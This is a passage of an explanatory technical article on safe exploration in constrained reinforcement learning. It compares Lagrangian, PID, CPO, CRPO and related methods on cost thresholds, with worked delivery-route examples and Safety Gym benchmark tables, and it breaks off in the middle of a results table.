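# Safe exploration under cost constraints: learning from past unsafe experiences without excessive caution

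## What a cost constraint asks of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the behaviour that brought more reward. Some of the actions it tries can do harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble parts in a factory. At first the arm may flail about at random, and people may be working nearby. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn from its own trials while keeping such harm within bounds.

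In constrained reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent a cost for unsafe behaviour, separate from the reward. The agent tries to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost per episode at or below a threshold that a person has set.

### The basic terms

At each time step, the agent observes a state s, such as the positions of a robot and the obstacles around it, and chooses an action a, such as a force on a wheel. It then receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, which gives either one action for each state or a probability for each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, often after a fixed number of steps, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

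An action's effects may appear only much later, so the agent needs to predict them. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action, if the agent keeps following its current policy. In a task with continuous positions and speeds, a table cannot hold all these values, so a neural network called the critic learns to approximate them. A cost critic does the same for future cost. It learns by moving its prediction for one step towards the cost just incurred plus its prediction for the next step, so an error at one state can spread to the states that lead there.

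A replay buffer stores past transitions, each recording a state, the action taken, the reward, the cost and the next state. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes replay as learning from remembered transitions. Many algorithms don't use a replay buffer. They collect a batch of experience with the current policy, update the policy, and discard the batch. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe it as a basic limit that an agent without a replay buffer or a model of its environment has to keep encountering unsafe events to keep learning about them.

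### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the distribution of starting states, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever came before. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function C and a cost threshold d. In the notation of Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, the task is to find the policy that solves

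maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce. The policies that meet the second line form the feasible set, and the agent's task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. A policy violates the constraint when its J_C exceeds d. A single step that incurs a cost is called unsafe, but a feasible policy may include some unsafe steps.

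With a cost threshold, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty in advance and subtract it from the reward. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may not learn anything. They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes a system usefully safer. The threshold d marks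 that point. When d is 25, a policy with an average cost of 3 therefore gets no credit over one with an average cost of 24, and it is the worse policy if it earns less reward.

Gao and colleagues discount the cost, while Ray and colleagues add it up undiscounted over an episode of 1,000 steps. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, warn that the threshold d has to be on the same scale as J_C. An agent that incurs a cost of 0.025 per step throughout such an episode has an undiscounted cost of 25, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost is about 2.5. Comparing the discounted cost with a threshold of 25 meant for the undiscounted cost would allow ten times the intended cost.

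### A worked example with two routes

Suppose an agent has to make the same delivery every episode. A short route through a cluttered yard earns a reward of 10 and costs 40 on average. A long route around the yard earns 4 and costs nothing. If the agent takes the short route with probability p, then

J_R = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

J_C = 40p

Return rises with p, so the best policy raises p until the cost reaches the threshold, which happens at p = d/40.

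| Cost threshold d | Best p | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 15 | 0.375 | 15 | 6.25 |
| 25 | 0.625 | 25 | 7.75 |
| 40 or more | 1 | 40 | 10 |

At d = 25, the optimal agent takes the costly route in five episodes out of eight for as long as it runs. It keeps returning to the yard even though it remembers what happened there. Repeating an unsafe action is evidence of a fault only if the policy's average cost is above d or the agent could have earned the same reward at lower cost.

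Substituting p = d/40 into the return gives 4 + 0.15d, so for d between 0 and 40, each extra unit of permitted cost adds 0.15 to the return. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formulation of a CMDP with λ, in which the policy maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d) and λ ≥ 0 is chosen to make that maximum as small as possible. (Training algorithms learn λ as they go, by methods described in the next section.) With λ = 0.15 and d = 25, the expression equals 7.75 for every p, so the agent has no reason to prefer one mixture to another. If λ were lower, the agent would always take the short route, and if it were higher, the agent would never take it. No fixed λ therefore singles out p = 0.625, which is determined by the threshold d.

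The example also requires a policy that can randomise. At d = 25, an agent that had to commit permanently to one route would have to take the long one. It would satisfy the constraint but earn a return of only 4, which is 3.75 less than it could earn by randomising.

### An average over episodes, and over one policy

In the example, every trip through the yard has a cost of about 40, well over the threshold of 25, but the policy still satisfies its constraint because J_C is an average and d does not limit the cost of any single episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) shows this spread in trained agents by tracking, for each task, the cumulative cost of one policy over 40 episodes against d = 25 and identifying the worst four. In the navigation tasks, the worst episodes accumulated cost over substantial parts of their length, so a single collision does not explain them.

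Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected-cost limit treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. A policy that costs 25 in every episode has the same J_C as one that costs nothing in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth. Where the second kind of policy is unacceptable, the average is the wrong quantity to constrain. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions the common replacement, conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. This constraint is much stricter. If each trip through the yard cost exactly 40, a limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes would cut p from 0.625 to 0.0625 and the return from 7.75 to 4.375. Most methods in the literature on constrained agents keep the plain average, so "safe" in their results means that the average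 cost is within the limit.

The training algorithm cannot observe J_C directly either, so it estimates the value from a batch of episodes. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, for their simpler robots. For the delivery agent at p = 0.625, the average over 30 episodes would typically differ from the true value by about 3.5, so a policy exactly at the threshold can look clearly safe in one batch and clearly unsafe in the next.

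Average cost is harder to estimate when the algorithm updates before episodes finish. Lim and Yoo ran 2,000 simulations in parallel and updated the policy after every ten steps. When they reused the cost of the last completed episodes, the policy for one navigation task ended at an average cost of 55.48 against a limit of 25. They then started the simulations at staggered points, so that each batch covered a whole episode's span, and the cost fell to 27.08. Adding a safety margin for the remaining uncertainty lowered the cost to 13.88 but also cut the reward from 14.57 to 7.56. With 8,000 simulations, and so better estimates, the method with the same kind of margin reached a reward of 18.83 at a cost of 21.19, which suggests that part of what looks like caution in an agent comes from uncertainty about its average cost.

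A second gap in the constraint is that it applies to one policy, while training produces a long series of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that many algorithms for CMDPs ensure safety only once they have converged and may violate the constraint during training. A policy that ends at J_C = 20 may have passed through hundreds of versions with J_C far above 25. Vignola and colleagues set a stricter goal, J_C(πₙ) ≤ d for the policy of every training episode n. To reach it, they must assume that the designer can certify at least one safe policy beforehand.

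A training run can meet the cost constraint and still include many unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for ten million steps. If episodes in such a run averaged exactly d = 25, the robot would take 250,000 unsafe steps during training. These do no harm in a simulator, but for a real machine the training cost, the total incurred while learning, can matter more than the behaviour of the final policy, so it needs to be measured separately.

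### The usual test tasks

Most experiments on these questions use a small family of simulated tasks. In Safety Gym, a robot moves around a cluttered floor. Point is a simple robot that turns and drives, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. In the Goal task the robot must reach a series of marked positions, in Button it must press the highlighted button among several, and in Push it must move a box to a target. The clutter includes hazards (circles on the ground that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the environment assigns a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. A name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the difficulty level; level 2 has much denser clutter than level 1.

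The environment rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so remembering where a hazard stood last time doesn't help the agent. The agent has to recognise the kind of situation that incurred a cost, such as moving fast towards a nearby hazard, which makes remembering unsafe experience usefully harder than it first appears.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite. It adds more robots, including the four-legged Ant, and a new task called Circle. In this task, the agent is rewarded for moving fast along a circle that extends past two walls, and it incurs a cost for every step beyond them. The suite also includes running robots from MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. These robots earn more reward the faster they run, but incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. In the speed tasks of *Safety through feedback in Constrained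 RL* (2024), the limit is half the top speed that an unconstrained agent reached after ten million training steps. Newer suites also use graded costs. For example, *CRAX* (2026) includes a cost that grows as the agent rises above a permitted height.

Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot may spend up to 2.5 per cent of its time doing something unsafe. Ji and colleagues kept that limit, and Lim and Yoo still used it to evaluate their navigation agents in November 2026. The limit is a convention and is not based on any analysis of harm. Some researchers use a different one. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), for example, evaluates its robots at a limit of 0.

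### Two ways to fail

An agent in a CMDP can fail by repeating unsafe actions, so that its average cost stays above d. It can also fail by being too cautious, avoiding states and actions that the threshold allows and earning less reward than a feasible policy could. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP* reports both failures in the Push tasks, where earlier methods either ran into obstacles or got stuck and never delivered the box.

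Ji and colleagues report measurements of this. In their table, PPO is a standard algorithm that ignores cost. PPO-Lag adds a learned penalty on cost to PPO, and TRPO-Lag adds the same kind of penalty to an older algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. The cost threshold is 25.

| Algorithm | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 cost | AntGoal2 return | AntGoal2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
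| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | 86.14 | 165.60 |
| PPO-Lag | 12.46 | 37.62 | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| TRPO-Lag | 18.99 | 22.87 | 4.44 | 13.45 |

A low return does not show that an agent has become safe. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lag lost more than half of the unconstrained return and its cost still stayed above the threshold, while TRPO-Lag got its cost below the threshold with a loss of a little over a quarter.

On AntGoal2, PPO-Lag incurred no cost but achieved almost no return. A better feasible policy existed, since TRPO-Lag found one with four times the return and a cost still well below 25. The best feasible return is unknown, and PPO's 86.14 is no guide to it because PPO incurred more than six times the permitted cost. It is also unclear from these figures why PPO-Lag's return was so low. Ray and colleagues found that constrained algorithms struggled to teach their four-legged robot to walk safely at all,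 and a robot that barely moves can also have a cost of zero. But PPO-Lag achieved a return of 21.33 at a cost of 23.60 with the same Ant on AntGoal1, which has less clutter, so an inability to walk is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

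## Enforcing a cost threshold with penalties and limited policy updates

Lagrangian methods enforce the cost threshold d by penalizing cost and adjusting the weight of the penalty during training. Other methods limit each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within d, or switch to reducing cost whenever the cost exceeds d. The methods differ in how much they retain about past violations, which helps explain whether an agent repeats them or becomes too cautious.

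### Lagrangian training

Lagrangian training alternates between two updates. With λ fixed, the algorithm first changes the policy to increase

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

It then estimates J_C from new episodes and changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a small learning rate. Cost above d raises λ and cost below d lowers it, but λ cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm never rewards cost. An action's reward advantage is the extra return it brings over the policy's average action in the same state, and its cost advantage is the extra cost. The policy update makes an action more likely when its reward advantage exceeds λ times its cost advantage.

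Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed policy, the objective is linear in λ. Solving for the best λ at every update therefore gives a "bang-bang" answer, either zero or the largest value allowed. Small steps avoid these jumps but introduce a delay.

The delivery agent example shows why this delay matters. The agent earns 10 at a cost of 40 on the short route and 4 at no cost on the long one, so the routes are equally attractive at λ = 0.15. With d = 25, η = 0.002 and λ starting at 0, λ rises by 0.002 × 15 = 0.03 per update while the agent takes the short route, and reaches 0.15 after five updates. But a neural network changes gradually, and λ keeps rising until the agent switches. If the policy takes 50 updates to react, λ reaches 1.5, ten times the value at which the routes are equally attractive. On the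 long route λ falls by 0.002 × 25 = 0.05 per update, so the short route becomes attractive again only after about 27 cost-free updates.

In those 27 updates the agent earns 4, although a feasible policy could earn 7.75. The excessive caution and the violation before it are part of the same oscillation. A larger η does not help if the policy still needs 50 updates to switch. At η = 0.004, for example, λ reaches 3 and takes more than 28 updates to come back down.

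Suppose the cycle then settles, with λ rising from 0.15 to 1.65 over 50 updates and falling back over the next 30. The agent takes the short route in 50 of these 80 updates, and the average cost is exactly 25. This share of 0.625 is the optimal mixture, although none of the 80 policies is optimal on its own. A designer who keeps the last policy gets a cost of 40 or a return of 4, depending on when training stopped.

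### The multiplier as a memory of past violations

As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences J_C − d. It therefore reflects how far the agent has exceeded the threshold in total, but not where it did so or which actions were responsible.

The same penalty per unit of cost, λ, therefore applies in every state. Suppose the delivery agent could also cut a corner elsewhere, gaining a reward of 0.1 for a cost of 0.2, which is worthwhile at any λ below 0.5. When violations in the yard have driven λ to 1.5, the agent has reason to stop cutting this corner too, even though it contributed almost nothing to the violations. λ then takes about 20 updates to drop below 0.5.

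A single penalty multiplier is still the right form for a limit on average cost, because the best policy incurs its permitted cost where each unit brings the most reward. The problem in the example is that the multiplier stays too high for too long. When the limit must hold in every state, however, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a single multiplier makes the policy too conservative in safe regions and leaves it unsafe in hazardous ones.

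A neural network can output a separate multiplier for each state, but Zhang and colleagues describe two problems with this remedy. The network can spread large multipliers from hazardous states to safe states nearby, and it can lose a valid multiplier once the policy stops visiting a state that is still dangerous. Their method trains the network towards an explicit target, the old multiplier plus a multiple of the current violation. It also adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multipliers are still adjusting.

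The threshold d also limits how fast the penalty weight λ can fall after an unsafe experience. Since cost is never negative, λ can fall by at most ηd per update. At d = 0 it can't fall, so one early accident raises the penalty for the rest of training.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the λ update as integral control, one part of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or a speed at a set value. They added the other two parts. At each update their algorithm computes

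Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

The integral term, K_I I, accumulates Δ over time as the ordinary method does, with K_I in the role of η. The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the present violation and becomes zero when the cost returns to d. The derivative term responds to a rise in cost even when the cost is below d, so it can act before a violation. It is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows an improvement.

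With K_I = 0.002 and K_P = 0.02, the proportional term adds 0.3 to the delivery agent's λ as soon as it takes the short route and subtracts 0.5 once it takes the long one. After 50 updates on the short route, the cautious phase now lasts 17 updates instead of 27. In practice, the higher early λ should also make the policy switch sooner. The proportional term can't hold the cost at d alone, because it gives a λ of 0.15 only while J_C is 32.5, which is a permanent violation, so the integral term has to supply λ once the cost is at d.

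A high λ also makes policy updates very large. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, so at λ = 1.5 reward has a weight of 0.4 and cost has a weight of 0.6.

In most of the Safety Gym tasks tested, the ordinary update made the cost oscillate or overshoot. Raising K_I reduced and eventually removed the oscillations but also lowered the return. On DoggoButton1, a fast integral term with K_I = 0.1 made λ swing between extremes. A moderate K_I of 0.001 with a proportional term kept λ fairly steady, damped most of the oscillation and preserved a high return. The derivative term removed the overshoot in the same task.

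The λ needed also depends on the size of the rewards. If all the delivery rewards were ten times larger, the routes would balance at λ = 1.5, and the ordinary update would take 50 steps to reach it instead of five. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Learning on PointGoal1 then looked nearly the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

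Later experiments are less favourable to PID Lagrangian. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and TRPO-Lag, even after considerable tuning. On the Car Goal task, PID Lagrangian had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lag (13.72 against 16.65), but the worst one per cent of its episodes had costs of at least 83, against 64 for TRPO-Lag. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), changing K_D from 1 to 0.001 on CarPush raised the violation rate from 51 to nearly 100 per cent and the average cost from 35 to 121. With several constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found stable behaviour only in a narrow range around K_I = 0.001.

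Stooke and colleagues mainly varied K_I and K_P under a single constraint, so their finding that PID control works across a wide range of settings may not extend to these cases. Good tuning reduces the oscillation both above and below the cost threshold. The agent can exceed the threshold for most of its training if the controller is badly tuned.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed an algorithm, CPO, that carries no price over from one update to the next. Given the current policy πₖ, it looks for the policy π that solves

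maximise E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages under πₖ, averaged over the states that πₖ visits and the actions that π would take there. The second line predicts the new policy's cost. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies within distance δ of πₖ form the trust region. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the approximate objective matches the true one in value and gradient at πₖ. The approximation becomes less accurate further from πₖ because a changed policy visits different states.

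One update has four steps:

1. The algorithm collects episodes with πₖ and estimates the cost and the gradients of reward and cost.
2. It treats reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters and D as quadratic, and solves for the best step. This gives a new multiplier each time.
3. If no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, it takes a recovery step instead, which moves in the direction that reduces cost and ignores reward.
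4. It shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints.

Suppose each update can change the delivery agent's probability p of taking the short route by at most 0.05. At p = 0.9 the cost is 36, and the lowest cost reachable in one update is 34, which is still above the threshold, so the algorithm takes a recovery step. Five such steps bring p to 0.65. A feasible policy is then within reach, and the next update sets p to 0.625. It stays there because there is no accumulated penalty to push the agent further towards the long route.

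Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the cost after each update that starts from a feasible problem:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The guarantee is weak for typical settings. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, but an agent that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted cost of only 100. The algorithm's safety in practice depends on how accurate its estimates are. For an extra margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

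In the CPO experiments, simulated robots ran in circles near a boundary or gathered apples among bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while Lagrangian training often corrected too much or too little. With the four-legged Ant, Lagrangian training roughly met the limit for about 350 updates, until the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could increase. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations with the simplest robot but could cut the return substantially. Fixed penalties also did badly with the Ant. A penalty of 1 led to enormous costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn reward.

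CPO's advantage did not carry over to harder tasks. *GUARD* (2023), a comparison across many robots, found that CPO and its relatives kept the reward high but compromised safety, particularly for robots with many joints. Lagrangian methods were the safest group overall, though they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. On this evidence, CPO tends to keep violating the cost limit, while Lagrangian training tends to become cautious after a period of violation. Both also depend on the cost critic, and Gao and colleagues found that its predictions were too low in both CPO and PID Lagrangian.

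*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduced PCPO, a related method that first takes a trust-region step to increase reward and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint.

### Alternating between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) removes the multiplier. The algorithm estimates J_C before each update. If the estimate is at most d plus a small tolerance, it takes one ordinary step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce cost. When training ends, it returns a policy drawn at random from those that passed the check.

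With steps of 0.05 and no tolerance, the delivery agent would alternate between p = 0.6 and p = 0.65, with costs of 24 and 26. A multiplier can keep penalising cost long after the agent has become safe, whereas CRPO resumes reward learning at the next update. However, this also makes it cross the threshold repeatedly. The tolerance lets CRPO accept costs above d, and a noisy estimate can make it accept a policy with an even higher cost, so it typically fails through a series of small violations.

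Under their assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that CRPO's violation and its shortfall in reward both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. For a Lagrangian method, the bound on violation shrinks as 1/T^¼, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many updates, compared with 100 times as many for CRPO. They tested CRPO with a tolerance of 0.5 on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm. It followed the limits almost exactly and met them sooner than a Lagrangian method with a tuned learning rate. These tasks are much simpler than the robot tasks in which CPO had difficulty.

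### Stochastic decision horizons

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) question whether a budget is the right model for every limit. For example, low torque later in a walk doesn't make up for overloading a joint now. Their method can also avoid waiting for a multiplier to adjust, because each violation directly reduces the reward the agent can expect.

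For a step with violation c, the algorithm computes a continuation factor α = exp(−kc), where k sets the strength of the penalty. It multiplies both the reward for that step and the discount factor by α. With k = 0.2 and c = 1, α is about 0.82, so one unsafe step reduces the reward from that step and all later steps by 18 per cent. The algorithm assigns this loss to the state and action that caused the violation. The replay buffer stores the original rewards and violations, so the algorithm can recompute α for old experience whenever k changes.

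α is the probability that an imaginary process survives the step, and the constraint requires a minimum chance of surviving to a randomly chosen time. The rewards must not be negative, or the agent would gain by cutting its future short. Adding a constant bonus at each step solves this problem. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a fixed multiplier on the survival constraint acts as this bonus. If the reward already includes such a bonus, the designer may not need to train a multiplier.

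Survival probability differs from average cost. At k = 0.2, a policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode has about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving an episode. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and nothing in the rest has the same J_C but about a 97.5 per cent chance of survival, so the method would strongly favour it despite the rare disaster.

Milosevic and colleagues built two versions. VT-MPO stops counting reward after an imaginary failure but keeps regularising the policy's later decisions, while AS-SAC drops those decisions too. They trained VT-MPO to walk with simulated humanoids under limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. On the most complex body, with 90 muscles, its best gait matched human data for 62.9 per cent of the walking cycle, against 64.6 per cent for an existing method that adapts its penalty on effort. VT-MPO reached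 its best result after 21 million steps and the other method after 90 million. The experiment shows that the approach can work without a trained multiplier, but not that it outperforms methods that use one, because the comparison included no Lagrangian method and only three training runs per method.

VT-MPO had the best overall balance of reward and cost in a comparison with Lagrangian methods and CPO on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. The clearest exception was CarButton, where AS-SAC with a fixed k either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward, depending on the setting. On PointGoal, neither version met the limit after one million steps. AS-SAC met it after three million, with an average cost of 23.3, but this varied by 11.4 between runs.

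### A unified Bellman operator

With a multiplier, enough reward can always pay for some cost. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* removes this exchange by capping the value of an action at a learned safety value. The designer supplies a safety margin g(s), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. A safety critic learns how small the margin will become if the agent continues with its current policy. A second critic learns the joint value, whose main part is

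min{ reward now + joint value of the next state, safety value }

If an action leads to failure, its safety value is negative, and its joint value cannot exceed that safety value, however large the expected reward. Each critic depends on the other, because the joint value determines the policy and the safety critic evaluates that policy. The algorithm updates the safety critic faster so that it can keep up with changes in the policy.

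If the cap is too low, it can make the agent too cautious. A safe state close to a hazard has a small margin, and its safety value may be less than the reward the agent could properly earn there. The proof of optimality therefore requires the designer to multiply g by a large factor. With γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 1 per step and a smallest safety value of 0.1, the factor is 1,010. Very large factors make training numerically unstable, so the designer has to find a workable factor by trial and error.

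The experiments used a version named JointSAC in 11 simulated environments, where a trained adversary disturbed the robot and the permitted cost was zero. The results below list reward, then cost, averaged over five training runs with 300 test episodes each. SAC-Lag adds a learned multiplier to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer.

| Environment | JointSAC | PPO-Lag | SAC-Lag | PCPO |
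|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 | 1,374 / 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 | 850 / 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah with speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0.00 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 | 453 / 0.01 |
| Ant with speed limit (v0) | 941 / 0.00 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 | −1,510 / 0.04 |

JointSAC's cost never averaged more than 0.03 in any environment. On Hopper it got more than twice as much reward as PCPO at almost the same cost, so its safety did not come from standing still. In the table, the Lagrangian methods sometimes got more reward than JointSAC, but always with some cost. PPO-Lag's cost on HalfCheetah averaged 152.87 with a standard deviation of 341 across the five runs, which is what one run at about 764 and four near zero would give.

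When the permitted cost is zero, λ can also never fall, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would rank at d = 25. JointSAC cannot use a positive threshold, so it would always send the delivery agent the long way round for a return of 4, which is the best possible result at d = 0 but needlessly cautious at any higher threshold.

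## Choosing the cost threshold and changing it during training

A training algorithm enforces whatever threshold d the designer chooses. If d is too low for the task, an agent that satisfies the constraint gets almost no reward. If d is too high, the agent can keep repeating unsafe actions without violating the constraint. The designer can also change d during training, for example by starting with a high value so the agent can find rewarding behaviour, then lowering it.

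### What a unit of cost means

The same total cost can represent very different amounts of harm. In the navigation tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a robot that spends 25 steps in one hazard incurs the same cost as a robot that touches 25 hazards for one step each. A designer who cares about the number of collisions, regardless of duration, needs a cost function that adds cost once per collision and a different threshold d. Once the unit of cost is clear, the designer can calculate d from an acceptable rate. For example, if a robot may spend 1 per cent of a 1,000-step episode in hazards, d is 10.

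Comparing d with an unconstrained agent's cost shows how strict the threshold is. Judging by the costs Ji and colleagues measured for PPO, the customary threshold of 25 requires a cut of about half on PointGoal1 and 85 per cent on AntGoal2. A d above the unconstrained cost requires no reduction, because the agent would meet it anyway.

### A threshold of 20 for every task

The designer also needs to know whether any useful policy meets the limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) normally set a separate threshold for each navigation task (20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button). They then repeated the experiments with a threshold of 20 for every task. PPO-Lag trained on the true cost, while the other three methods learned a cost function from feedback on the agent's behaviour. The table gives the returns.

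| Method | Goal, d = 20 | Push, d = 35 | Push, d = 20 | Button, d = 40 | Button, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 23.50 | 4.77 | 1.81 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| PbCRL | 23.41 | 3.20 | 1.77 | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| PPO-BT | 24.26 | 4.09 | 1.90 | 9.01 | 1.97 |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 1.07 | 0.73 | −2.01 | −2.73 |

Li and colleagues describe the returns on Push and Button as near zero for all methods, which made the methods impossible to tell apart. This is slightly overstated for PPO-Lag, which kept 38 per cent of its return on Push and 29 per cent on Button. RLSF's returns were already close to or below zero at the looser thresholds. Goal remained solvable, but its results did not change because 20 was already its usual threshold.

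The two sets of runs also give a rough estimate of how much return is lost for each unit of cost removed. On Push, PPO-Lag's measured cost fell from 36.17 to 19.82, and return fell by about 0.18 per unit of cost removed. On Button, return fell by about 0.32 per unit. These slopes correspond to the 0.15 in the delivery example.

The collapse doesn't prove that no good policy exists at a threshold of 20. PbCRL uses the same policy update as PPO-Lag, so its failure adds little independent evidence. Li and colleagues set a looser threshold d for harder tasks to keep the comparison informative. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a harder task does not make a collision with a person more acceptable.

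When nobody can state d as a number, PbCRL learns a cost function with a threshold of zero from people who compare pairs of episodes and label each episode safe or unsafe. The standard way of fitting this function ranks the episodes roughly correctly but underestimates the cost of the worst ones, since one collision often leads to several more. For example, on Goal, PPO-BT met its learned limit, but its true cost was 26.97, above the threshold of 20.

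PbCRL corrects for this by pushing the learned cost of unsafe episodes at least a margin δ above zero. On Goal, the true cost was 28.05 and the return 24.55 with no margin. A margin of 1 lowered the cost to 18.50 and the return to 23.41, and a margin of 2 lowered them to 16.49 and 22.51. The designer no longer has to choose d but must choose δ, which has a similar effect on caution.

### When the threshold is zero

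In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept a positive threshold d for costs such as battery use or wear, but not for catastrophic failures. They argue that a positive d for such failures confuses the safety requirement with a setting that people tune to make training work.

At d = 0, CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps that ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues show that these steps can make an agent too cautious. In their small example, the agent has to enter a second state to earn reward. One action there is safe and earns reward, and another can incur a cost. An agent that still sometimes takes the unsafe action can cut its cost fastest by not entering the state. CPO therefore never raises the probability of entering, although a policy that enters and then acts safely would earn more reward at zero cost.

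SB-TRPO asks each update for only part of the possible cost reduction. It proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the step that cuts cost most within the trust region, and the step that raises reward most.
2. It multiplies the largest predicted cost cut by the safety bias β, which is 0.75 in the main experiments.
3. It mixes the two steps, giving the cost step just enough weight to achieve that reduction.
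4. It shortens the mixed step if the sampled data show that it would raise cost or leave the trust region.

Suppose the cost step lowers cost by 4 and the reward step raises it by 2. With β = 0.75, the update has to lower cost by 3, so the cost step gets a weight of 5/6 and the reward step gets 1/6. At β = 1, the method amounts to CPO. For finite problems and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that any β below 1 leads to the lowest achievable cost and the best reward available at that cost.

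They trained agents for 20 million steps on seven tasks and compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods. Safe probability is the share of episodes with no cost. Safe reward is the average return, counting episodes with any cost as zero. The table gives safe reward, then safe probability. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies.

| Method and threshold | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Swimmer with speed limit |
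|---|---|---|---|---|
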